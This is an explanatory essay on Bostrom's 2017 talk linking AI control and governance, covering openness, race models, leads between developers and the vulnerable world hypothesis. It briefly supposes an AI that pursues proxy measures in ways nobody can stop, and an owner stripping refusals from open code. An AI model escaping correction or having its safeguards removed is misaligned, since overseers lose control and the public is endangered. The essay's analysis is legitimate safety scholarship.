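# Bostrom's 2017 Asilomar talk on how AI alignment and AI governance interact

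## The talk and the two problems it connects

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers intend. AI governance covers the laws, norms, agreements and institutions that determine who builds such systems, under what conditions and for whose benefit. On 7 January 2017 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, gave a short talk called *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. "Control problem" was his name for what most researchers now call the alignment problem. Bostrom argued that a good outcome from very advanced AI requires solving both problems. He also argued that how openly developers share their work, which is a governance choice, affects whether anyone can finish the safety work in time.

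Bostrom spoke at a conference in Asilomar, California, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme. His talk was part of a three-hour session on Saturday afternoon called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", which also had talks by Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. After the talks, one panel addressed what outcomes are likely if someone develops human-level general AI, and another addressed what people can do now to make a positive outcome more probable. The second panel was called "Technical research agenda", and law and policy had a separate session on Sunday morning, but Bostrom's talk dealt with both technical research and policy.

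The subject was still slightly disreputable. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, an attendee's account on Slate Star Codex, describes an afternoon on superintelligence placed between safer topics such as unemployment and autonomous weapons, and applause for a call to break the taboo on AI safety research. Conference policy discouraged people from reporting who had said what. The organisers did post Bostrom's slides and a video, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) covers the talk in one sentence. No public transcript seems to exist, so an account of the argument must rely on the terse slides and two papers from the same period.

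*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) is the more important of the two papers. It was a technical report that the journal *Global Policy* published as an article in May 2017, four months after the talk. Bostrom thanked Legg and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, among others, for comments on it. The other paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), was originally titled "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI" and did not come out in a book until 2020. Its public text is a 2018 revision, so its wording is weaker evidence of what Bostrom had in mind in January 2017.

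### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom answered the question about likely outcomes with one word: "Superintelligence". He and his colleagues use the term for general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities and can bring about revolutionary advances across much of the economy. His answer names another stage of development instead of the outcome the organisers asked about. His point is that the process does not stop at human level. The policy paper describes one way it could continue, in which early superintelligent systems might quickly build better ones. Theorists call this an intelligence explosion. Bostrom and his colleagues treat this as an assumption, without trying to show that it will happen, and ask what would follow, noting only that many AI researchers took the prospect seriously.

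Bostrom's slides use the game of Go to make the case. In October 2015 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. Bostrom quoted five of Lee's remarks in order. Based on the games against Fan, Lee expected to win "by a near landslide". (The slide dates this remark to October 2015, but DeepMind kept the Fan match secret until late January 2016, so Lee must have said it later.) In February he had heard that the program was getting stronger, but he was confident that he could win "at least this time". He then lost on 9, 10 and 12 March, and said he was surprised after the first loss, speechless after the second and powerless after the third.

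Lee correctly expected the program to keep improving, but he underestimated how fast. In CTV News' February report *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*, he predicted a score of 5–0 or 4–1 because he thought the program had not had enough time to improve since October. He also doubted that he could still win a year later. On the eve of the match, he conceded that he might lose a game, according to Yoon (2016) in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*. He had judged the program by its strength at one point in time and allowed about a year for it to overtake him, but it took five months.

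Bostrom's slide ends with the third game. Lee won the fourth and lost the fifth, and DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016) quoted him afterwards as thinking that humans still had "a good chance". But the best human and the best program could seriously compete with each other for less than a year. A stronger version of AlphaGo played professionals online between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017 and won sixty games in a row, the last of them three days before Bostrom spoke.

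The AlphaGo example shows that human ability need not be a plateau, and that an expert who looks at a system's present level can badly misjudge where it will be in a few months. It shows little more than that. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo could practise by playing tens of millions of games against itself, which is not possible for most of what people do. The speed of overtaking also varies. Chess programs, for example, took decades to climb from amateur to champion strength. The match is also no evidence for an intelligence explosion, because DeepMind's engineers, not AlphaGo, designed AlphaGo's successor.

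### Two problems, neither sufficient alone

When asked what people can do now, Bostrom answered that they can solve intelligence, scalable control, and the AI governance problem. Solving intelligence means building the technology, without which nobody gets its benefits. "Scalable" presumably means that control methods must keep working as systems become more capable.

Bostrom defines the control problem as "how to design AI systems such that they do what their designers intend". This definition does not cover whether the designers intend anything good. That question belongs to the governance problem, which the openness paper calls the political problem. It is the problem of how to reach a situation in which the individuals or institutions that advanced AI empowers use it to promote the common good. Bostrom kept both definitions in the journal version. Bostrom and colleagues use "governance"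 to include not only government but also the norms and arrangements that arise among technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations.

Two invented cases, neither of them Bostrom's, show why both solutions are necessary. In the first, a dictator acquires an AI system that obeys him perfectly. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, clerks and policemen, who can refuse orders or carry them out badly, but with a sufficiently capable system he no longer needs them. Solving the control problem has then left the people he rules worse off. A signatory of the Asilomar principles, the guidelines that came out of the conference, made a similar point in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, saying that even perfect AI would leave a social and political problem of guarding against abuse.

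Now suppose instead that a coalition of democracies builds the system, under a treaty that shares the benefits with every country. The coalition means well and its institutions work. But its engineers have trained the system to score highly on measures that only approximate what they want. Once the system has real power, it pursues those measures in ways nobody intended and nobody can stop. The governance problem is practically solved, but that does not help, because the system does not have the coalition's goals.

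For the control problem, Bostrom had a list of work to point to. His slide of technical research agendas is a fair record of how the field looked at the start of 2017, and it has eleven entries:

- inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour
- adversarial examples, inputs that someone has constructed to fool a model
- models of control failure
- approval-maximizing agents
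- imitation agents
- architectural composition
- corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown
- foundations of reflective agents
- detecting context change
- interpretability and explanation
- control diversification

The only text on the next slide is "the AI governance problem" followed by an ellipsis. Bostrom may have elaborated aloud, but he showed no matching list.

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what the common good is. In the policy paper, Bostrom and colleagues address this with what they call a "vector field" approach. Let *X* be the weight that someone thinks states should now give to a goal, such as economic equality, and let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. They look for a function *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*), the weight that the same person should give the goal in those circumstances. In the simplest case,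 *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) = *X* + *c*, so an egalitarian and a libertarian start from different values of *X* but should both move by the same amount *c*. The name comes from giving each starting position an arrow that shows this change. The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern, since otherwise, as they concede, *f* is just a lookup table. They also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow, such as telling two countries to attack each other more because new circumstances gave them stronger reasons to.

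It is fairly clear that people should value global coordination more than they do today if its absence could lead developers to drop safety measures in a race. It is harder to say how soon superintelligence should arrive. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has reason to want its benefits soon, and even a modest delay matters on this view because, as Bostrom points out, almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year. But someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care far more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom says the long-term case for or against openness may depend on which of these aims one has, and a change in circumstances would not settle which aim to choose.

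### How one problem changes the other

The title of the talk claims that the problems of control and governance interact, meaning that what happens with one changes how hard the other is. This is stronger than saying that both must be solved, because two requirements can both be necessary and still be independent. A car needs working brakes and a sober driver, but a mechanic can fix the brakes without knowing who will drive. If control and governance were independent in this way, computer scientists could work on one and diplomats on the other with little need to meet.

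The effect of governance on control is easier to see than the reverse. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers who are racing to be first may invest less in safety research, refuse delays for installing and testing controls, and avoid any control method that hampers performance. Slate Star Codex reported the same worry from Asilomar, that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first mover gains a large advantage, both will probably skip the safety testing. The teams in this scenario have the technical skill but lack an arrangement that would let them use it.

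The difficulty of control also affects governance, though this reasoning goes somewhat beyond what Bostrom wrote. If a safe system took no longer to build and worked just as well as an unsafe one, a race would do much less damage, because nobody would gain by cutting corners. If control does slow development or reduce performance, part of the task for governance is to make room for those losses, through an agreement among rivals or a front-runner with a large enough lead. Reliable control also makes it matter more who holds it, as the dictator's case shows.

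Some measures help with both problems. Bostrom argues that developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI, even if a rival develops it first, have less motive to put speed before safety and will find it easier to cooperate. Other measures help with one problem but worsen the other. Openness, his main example, helps governance by making it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but it hurts control by shortening the foremost developer's lead over its nearest rival. It is hard to deny that some interaction of this kind exists, but its size, and whether the loss outweighs the gain, are much more open to dispute.

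### What openness covers

On the slide Bostrom put a question mark under the word "Openness" and listed six things that an AI project can share:

- safety measures
- values
- capability, which he put in brackets
- source code and platforms
- science
- training data, environments and benchmarks

A project can be open about some of these and closed about others, for instance by publishing its safety methods and goals but keeping its code private. Each form of openness also comes in degrees. In the openness paper, Bostrom calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions" and imagines an extreme case, a laboratory with webcams and microphones that are always on, so that outsiders can follow research conversations and management meetings. The leading companies of 2016 were much less open than that, but they presented their latest work at conferences and released much of their software, and he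 judged them highly open.

The order of the list may be deliberate. Openness about safety measures and values comes first, and Bostrom regards it as good on almost any view. He has more doubts about sharing code and science. Capability comes between them in brackets, which fits his mixed verdict on it. If outsiders know what a system can do, societies can plan and governments can see when to step in, but in one simple model of an AI race the same knowledge makes developers take more risks. When Bostrom writes "openness" without qualification, he means promptly releasing source code and platforms and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. His argument about the lead concerns openness in that narrower sense.

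## How openness shortens the lead, and why a short lead threatens safety

The talk's central claim, on a slide headed "Observation", is that openness reduces the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower. Bostrom guessed that this lead would be a couple of years if developers shared little and a few months if they shared a lot, and he put a question mark after each guess. With maximal openness the lead would be zero. He put no question mark after that figure, presumably because it describes a limiting case and not a world he expected.

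Bostrom describes the mechanism in his openness paper. Developers progress at different speeds partly because each knows things the others haven't worked out. If they can all read the same algorithms, or even run the same source code, he argues that the main remaining differences are in computing power and data, and more of them can build systems close to the state of the art. Copying an idea still takes time and effort, which would explain why a high degree of openness leaves a lead of some months. A lead of zero is harder to reach than the slide implies, because a company with ten times its rivals' computing power could publish everything and stay ahead. Eliminating the lead therefore requires equal resources as well as complete openness.

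Bostrom granted that openness lowers the risk of monopoly by a small group. Reducing that risk was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015. He quotes Elon Musk, one of the founders, as saying that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible.

The size of the benefit depends on what is scarce. If hardware is scarce, openness shifts influence towards governments and others who are already rich, because they can buy it. If the world already has enough hardware and lacks only one last idea, openness can help a small group take control of the future. A team working in secret has to make every discovery itself, which strongly favours large teams. When research is open, the winner is whoever adds the last idea to the shared stock, so a team of ten has roughly a tenth of the chance of a team of a hundred, which makes it a serious contender.

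### Two conditions for "doom"

Bostrom's next slide begins "Suppose that…" and lists three conditions separated by "OR", with the word "doom" alongside. The first is that safety requires significant extra work after the AI is complete. The second is that operating the AI safely initially reduces its performance significantly. The third concerns dangerous inventions that come after advanced AI. He presumably meant that any one of these is enough for doom if the lead is short, since in the openness paper a long lead makes the first two manageable.

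Extra safety work might have to wait until the end of development because a control method can depend on the details of the system it controls. Bostrom's example is a method that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI works. Assume that the nearest rival does no such work and keeps developing at its old speed. A developer with a lead of 24 months finishes its controls with 18 months to spare. If the lead is 3 months, the rival catches up halfway through the work and has an equally capable system without controls for the remaining three months. A developer with no lead falls behind as soon as it starts the work.

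Openness might also shorten the six months of safety work, since outsiders can find flaws that a developer has missed. Outsiders who can see a system can also help make it more powerful, but Bostrom gives two reasons why safety might gain more from their help. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which they can test more objectively, so outsiders have more errors about safety to correct. And because everyone benefits from safety, people with no stake in the product are comparatively more likely to work on it. (For an unusually conscientious team, the effect could be the reverse if less careful outsiders joined in.) In the example, outsiders would have to halve the safety work for a three-month lead to be enough. Their help is also a better argument for letting them examine safety than for publishing the code, because they can do part of this work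 without the code.

The first condition may be false or only partly true. It fits an AI that one team completes on a definite date, but companies now release a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and can develop many of their control methods on the earlier ones. They would still have to work out whatever a new model needs that no one could have learned from earlier models.

Bostrom's example of a performance penalty is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If AI systems doubled in speed every six months, making up for that slowdown would take about 6.64 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 100 ≈ 6.64), or about 40 months. A lead of 24 months would be too short, since its four doublings would make up for only a 16-fold slowdown. A lead of 3 months would allow half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4, so the safe system could be at most about 30 per cent slower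 than the unsafe one. The six-month doubling time is invented, but with any steady doubling time, the slowdown a developer can make up for grows exponentially with its lead.

Bostrom thought the penalty might be temporary, lasting only until someone finds control methods with a smaller one. If it is permanent, the frontrunner would have to use its lead to bring about enough global coordination to stop others from launching faster and less desirable systems, which would be hard to do in two years, let alone three months.

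### Many rivals instead of one

A tighter race also has more competitors near the front. Bostrom expects that a large enough pool of competitors will contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of being that careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 19 per cent with two rivals (1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>) and 65 per cent with ten (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Independence is an unrealistic assumption, because developers watch each other and tend to become careful or careless together. But the team that goes ahead need not be reckless. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so among ten careful teams, the most optimistic one may determine how fast the others move.

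Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, a response to the founding of OpenAI, illustrates this argument with two hypothetical researchers. Dr. Good will test his AI for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral skips testing to finish first and so would win a fair race. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join him and give him a lead, but if he publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

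OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman argued against this in an interview that the essay quotes. He said that most people are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. If a single dominant AI went wrong, he argued, nothing would be able to counteract it.

Bostrom calls this line of thought "quite problematic". A large number of AIs may not act in the interests of humans, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species. If the AIs are copies or slight variants of one design, they may all share a flaw, and openness makes this more likely because laboratories can build on the same code. Different AIs may also interact in ways that nobody expected, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Bostrom can imagine the idea working in a world where AIs with different goals compete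 for human customers as companies do, but this would require a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs. He compares humans without such a state to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever strong power seemed likely to win.

Altman's argument works better against misuse than against loss of control. It relies on most owners being able to control their AIs and use them against the few who do harm, but if nobody has solved the control problem, there may be no reliable AIs to use. Slate Star Codex similarly concludes that OpenAI's plan makes most sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

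### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) expresses the worry about races as a small mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

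In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues assumed that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They worked out this equilibrium for three conditions: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's.

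When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends directly on its lead. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the top two teams, and *s* the leader's safety level. To win, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so its payoff would be just under *s* − Δ at best. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains by undercutting whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the leader must lower its safety to that level to stay in front. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With *e* = 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. This is close to Bostrom's argument about the lead, but it adds that reducing hostility can improve safety as much as lengthening the lead.

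Averaged over all possible capabilities, the model's formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2, a value chosen here for illustration:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here. However, more teams can lower it when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks with safety. More surprisingly, knowledge also raises the risk. In this example, two teams that know nothing take every precaution, because skipping one is too unlikely to change who wins. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader drops precautions when the gap is narrow, and a wide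 gap can't offset this because the leader would have taken every precaution anyway.

That result depends on assuming that the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a team with a lower score win by luck. A parameter they call decisiveness determines how much a small advantage counts. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find they are close and cut corners, or find they are far apart and compete less. The corner-cutting effect is larger only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. They expect high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That describes much of current AI development fairly well, so the older warning may still apply.

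A wider gap is also not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology now or first learn how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use the technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. An experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), points in a similar direction. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. Volunteers in a game are weak evidence about companies or governments. Still, Bostrom's argument is mostly about the leader's freedom to wait, and a long lead might worsen the separate danger of a desperate follower.

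All these games end when someone wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large, the leader develops up to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the danger is moderate, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends partly on what each firm expects of the other. Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the pause more tempting. The 2013 model reaches a different conclusion because of timing, since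 information encourages restraint only if rivals can react to what they learn.

A developer with a long lead may not spend it on safety. Bostrom says only that a frontrunner "might" have enough slack. One reason is that a developer may not know it has a lead, as happened to the US with the first atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that this was improbable, but some of the physicists stayed worried until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

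Racing to build a lead can also use up the time the lead was supposed to provide. Much safety research consists of testing existing systems, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, so faster development leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety. The two-year lead in Bostrom's low-openness case would therefore help safety less if the leader had gained it by hurrying.

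### Leads in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's guesses about the lead can now be partly tested. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models (the numbers a model learns in training) secret, yet these models are very close in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which were tied. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). A different index, from Artificial Analysis, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence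 Index*, 2026).

Who leads also depends on the task. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

So a lead can be short without much openness. The guess of a couple of years looks too long for public models, although this is an imperfect test because these companies still publish some of their research. Bostrom noted in 2016 that staff and interns carry ideas between employers, and secrecy about code does not stop that. This weakens the case for secrecy, because more of it would not necessarily restore a long lead. It also makes the danger more pressing, since rivals are already close enough to overtake the leader during a six-month pause.

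Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a better idea of what openness adds. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, up from three months in its previous measurement. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index and found on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo.

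These figures roughly match Bostrom's "few months", though releasing weights is less than full openness, since a company can still keep its training data and methods secret. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap in private tests. In the six-month example, a four-month lag would let anyone with enough computing power run a comparable model two months before the leader has finished its safety work. If the lag is nearly eight months, the leader would finish with some time to spare.

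All of this concerns models that the public can use, and as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The report relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, so it is evidence of what insiders think and does not measure the danger. But it describes a situation very like Bostrom's first condition, in which the models already work and the safety methods are not ready. Because these models are private, nobody outside the companies can tell how long the real leads are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that makes mutual restraint harder.

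There is less evidence about the performance penalty. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes its model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. If so, a model can currently be well aligned and still lead in performance, and a hundredfold slowdown looks far from current experience. But outperforming rivals does not show how much faster or more capable the same model would have been without its safeguards, and there is little good public evidence on that for the newest models. The penalty is different for a company that withholds a finished model because it is unsafe. The company earns nothing from selling that model while its rivals sell theirs, although it can still use the model in its own research.

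## Dangerous inventions after advanced AI, and conditional stabilization

The third condition on the "doom" slide is that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true after the transition to advanced AI. On the next slide, Bostrom defined the hypothesis as the claim that, at some level of technology, offence has such an advantage over defence that any small group of reasonably competent people with access to the technology could destroy the world, whatever anyone else did afterwards. He listed three candidate technologies, each with a question mark: biotechnology, nanotechnology and a "doomsday device".

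AI, which is not on that list, could speed up the invention of everything on it. The first two conditions are about unsafe AI, but the third can bring disaster even if every AI is perfectly controlled. If everyone owned a superintelligent assistant that always obeyed, one owner could ask for a pathogen that could kill billions. A developer could train the assistant to refuse, but under maximal openness the owner could take the code and remove the refusal. Solving the control problem might even make things worse, since an unreliable AI could botch the pathogen's design.

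In the openness paper, Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors can make it, he expects that somebody will eventually release it, perhaps by accident, in a war, for blackmail or out of a wish to destroy. So openness matters here mainly because it equips more people, and only secondarily because it shortens the lead.

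Suppose that one person in a million would use such a weapon. If a thousand people have access to it, the chance that at least one would use it is 0.1 per cent. With a million people it is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is practically certain.

### The 2019 version

Bostrom changed the definition in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Under the new definition, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for a world where states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

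The threshold for harm is lower than on the slide. "Devastation" means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The new definition also fills a gap in the slide's argument, which goes from what a small group *could* do to doom with no explanation of why anyone would do it or why nobody would stop them beforehand.

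Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, only the first of which closely resembles the version in the talk.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
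| 2b | Very many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Whether a technology creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that a race to superintelligence could be a type 2a vulnerability, so the 2019 hypothesis also covers much of the danger that the talk treated under its first two conditions.

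Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that it should be taken seriously because dangerous possibilities can be invisible until someone understands the science. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never see a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could start one that spread across the planet, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The example shows that such a world is conceivable, but not how likely humans are to live in one.

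*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that a few may be enough. He also estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. If the required number is equally likely to lie in any of six successive powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers removes about 5 per cent of the risk (log<sub>10</sub> 2 ÷ 6). With three powers of ten, it removes about 10 per cent.

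The same arithmetic applies to access. Halving the number of people who can get a weapon would achieve little, but cutting that number to a thousandth would remove half the risk in the first case above and all of it in the second. Mild restrictions on openness are therefore a poor defence against this kind of danger.

### What conditional stabilization requires

Bostrom listed "conditional stabilization" as a desired property in his recommendations but did not define it. In the policy paper, he and his colleagues define it to mean that AI development and its political context should be such that, if a catastrophic failure of global coordination would occur without drastic measures, someone takes those measures in time.

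The "if" part concerns what would happen without intervention, so someone has to predict it. If the measures work, nobody will see whether the catastrophe would have happened without them. Read literally, the definition also rules out doing too little but not doing too much. A permanent world police state would satisfy it, because the drastic measures would always be in place. The word "conditional" suggests that Bostrom also wanted to avoid such measures when they are unnecessary.

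Bostrom and his colleagues mention two possibilities for who should act. Governments could gradually strengthen global institutions until they can act together, or the world could favour a path of development that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world in an emergency. The second possibility fits badly with the talk's concern about a small group monopolizing the benefits of AI. Bostrom and his colleagues say such actors might strictly suppress dangerous technology or knowledge, set up intensive global surveillance, or establish a singleton.

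Suppression is the least intrusive of these options and probably the least durable. Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering in 1933 that nuclear bombs are easy to make. If Szilard asks colleagues to stop publishing but doesn't say why, few will listen, and if he explains, he spreads the secret. Even if he told no one, others would eventually rediscover it. But a delay still helps if defenders can use the time, so AI companies have a reason to withhold dangerous findings, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with cryptography results in December 2026.

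Bostrom describes a surveillance system called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the total is roughly $1.1 trillion, which is below 1 per cent of 2017 output only if output is adjusted for price differences between countries.

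Such a system might stop a lone terrorist but not a government that wants to attack another. Bostrom notes that stronger state control over domestic populations may even have made wars worse, by helping governments tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Addressing Type 2a vulnerabilities requires some authority over states.

### A singleton without a small ruling group

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent threats to its existence and effectively control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave most decisions to its members.

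A singleton is therefore different from the capture of the future by a small group, and either can exist without the other. If every country joined a federation whose elected parliament alone could authorize dangerous biological research, the federation would be a singleton, but billions of voters would share control of it. If three dictators instead divided the world between them and remained enemies, a tiny group would have captured the future, but there would be no singleton, because no agency above the three could stop them from developing doomsday weapons against each other.

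Openness is supposed to guard against rule by a small group, but according to the openness paper, it also makes a singleton less likely. In a vulnerable world, this would make it harder to form an authority that could protect everyone. Bostrom suggests that global coordination may be easier to reach if fewer actors have advanced AI at first. But those few actors may not agree, and if they do, they may exclude everyone else.

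### The surveillance objection

Stabilizing the world against dangerous inventions may do more harm than the inventions would. A writer on Econlib (2008) warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government that turns totalitarian, although he added that he had never lost sleep over the prospect. Much of the argument appears in Bostrom's own account of singletons. A badly run state may fall behind its rivals, lose people to emigration, or face invasion or a revolution inspired by a better society abroad. A bad world government would face none of these pressures because there would be no other states, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

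This danger remains even if the state starts with good intentions. Bostrom quotes a passage by Sanchez (2013) about a state that installs cameras in every home and activates them only by warrant. It might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous, or merely panicked, came to power. A critic can add that tyranny is a familiar danger, while nobody knows whether the invention meant to justify the cameras is possible.

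Bostrom accepts that surveillance and world government could have terrible consequences, and he gives no overall verdict on them. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides one reason in their favour, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. To use invented numbers, suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance of devastation without such a system, and that the system would halve that chance. Someone who considers lasting tyranny and devastation equally bad should then build the system only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 10 percentage points. There is no good way to estimate the real numbers.

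In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the essay's author concedes that Bostrom's case is limited in this way but considers even the narrow claim wrong.

Bostrom also replies that states could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused, and that they could design it to require the consent of several independent parties before it operates. He argues that a careful project in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a hasty one in a crisis. This argument works only if the hasty project would otherwise have happened, and a government in a crisis could also take over the careful one.

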